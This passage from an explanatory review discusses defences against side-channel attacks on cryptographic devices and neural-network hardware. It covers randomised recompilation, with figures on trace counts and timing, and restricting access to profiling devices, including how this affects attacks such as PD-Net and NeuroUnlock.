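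Gu and colleagues then built a randomised version. Before each encryption, the device recompiles its code with zero, one or two extra instructions at each of three sensitive places. Attackers who trained on 50,000 traces with the defence on all failed to recover the key byte within 10,000 traces. With one-bit labels and no defence, a convolutional network needed 300 traces. Inserting ordinary instructions at random places raised that to 2,650, so choosing the places and instructions carefully made a difference.

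The defence tripled the running time, from 5,482 to 16,418 cycles on average, mostly because of the recompilation. The device must also be able to compile code, which many small chips cannot do. Gu and colleagues argue that attackers could not defeat the defence by realigning the traces or removing the extra instructions, but they did not test this.

### Limiting access to profiling devices

A manufacturer can make profiling harder by restricting sales or by preventing buyers from loading known keys or switching off the random masks and delays. These restrictions matter most for specialised security chips and do little to protect neural networks on ordinary hardware, where Li and colleagues assume that a local attacker can profile an identical off-the-shelf device.

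Restricting access does not remove leakage. PD-Net can sometimes succeed without a copy of the target, and correlation power analysis needs no profiling device.

NeuroUnlock needs the disguising tool to produce its training examples, so keeping the tool private would make the attack harder, but only until someone leaked or reconstructed it. NeurObfuscator's developers published its source code.
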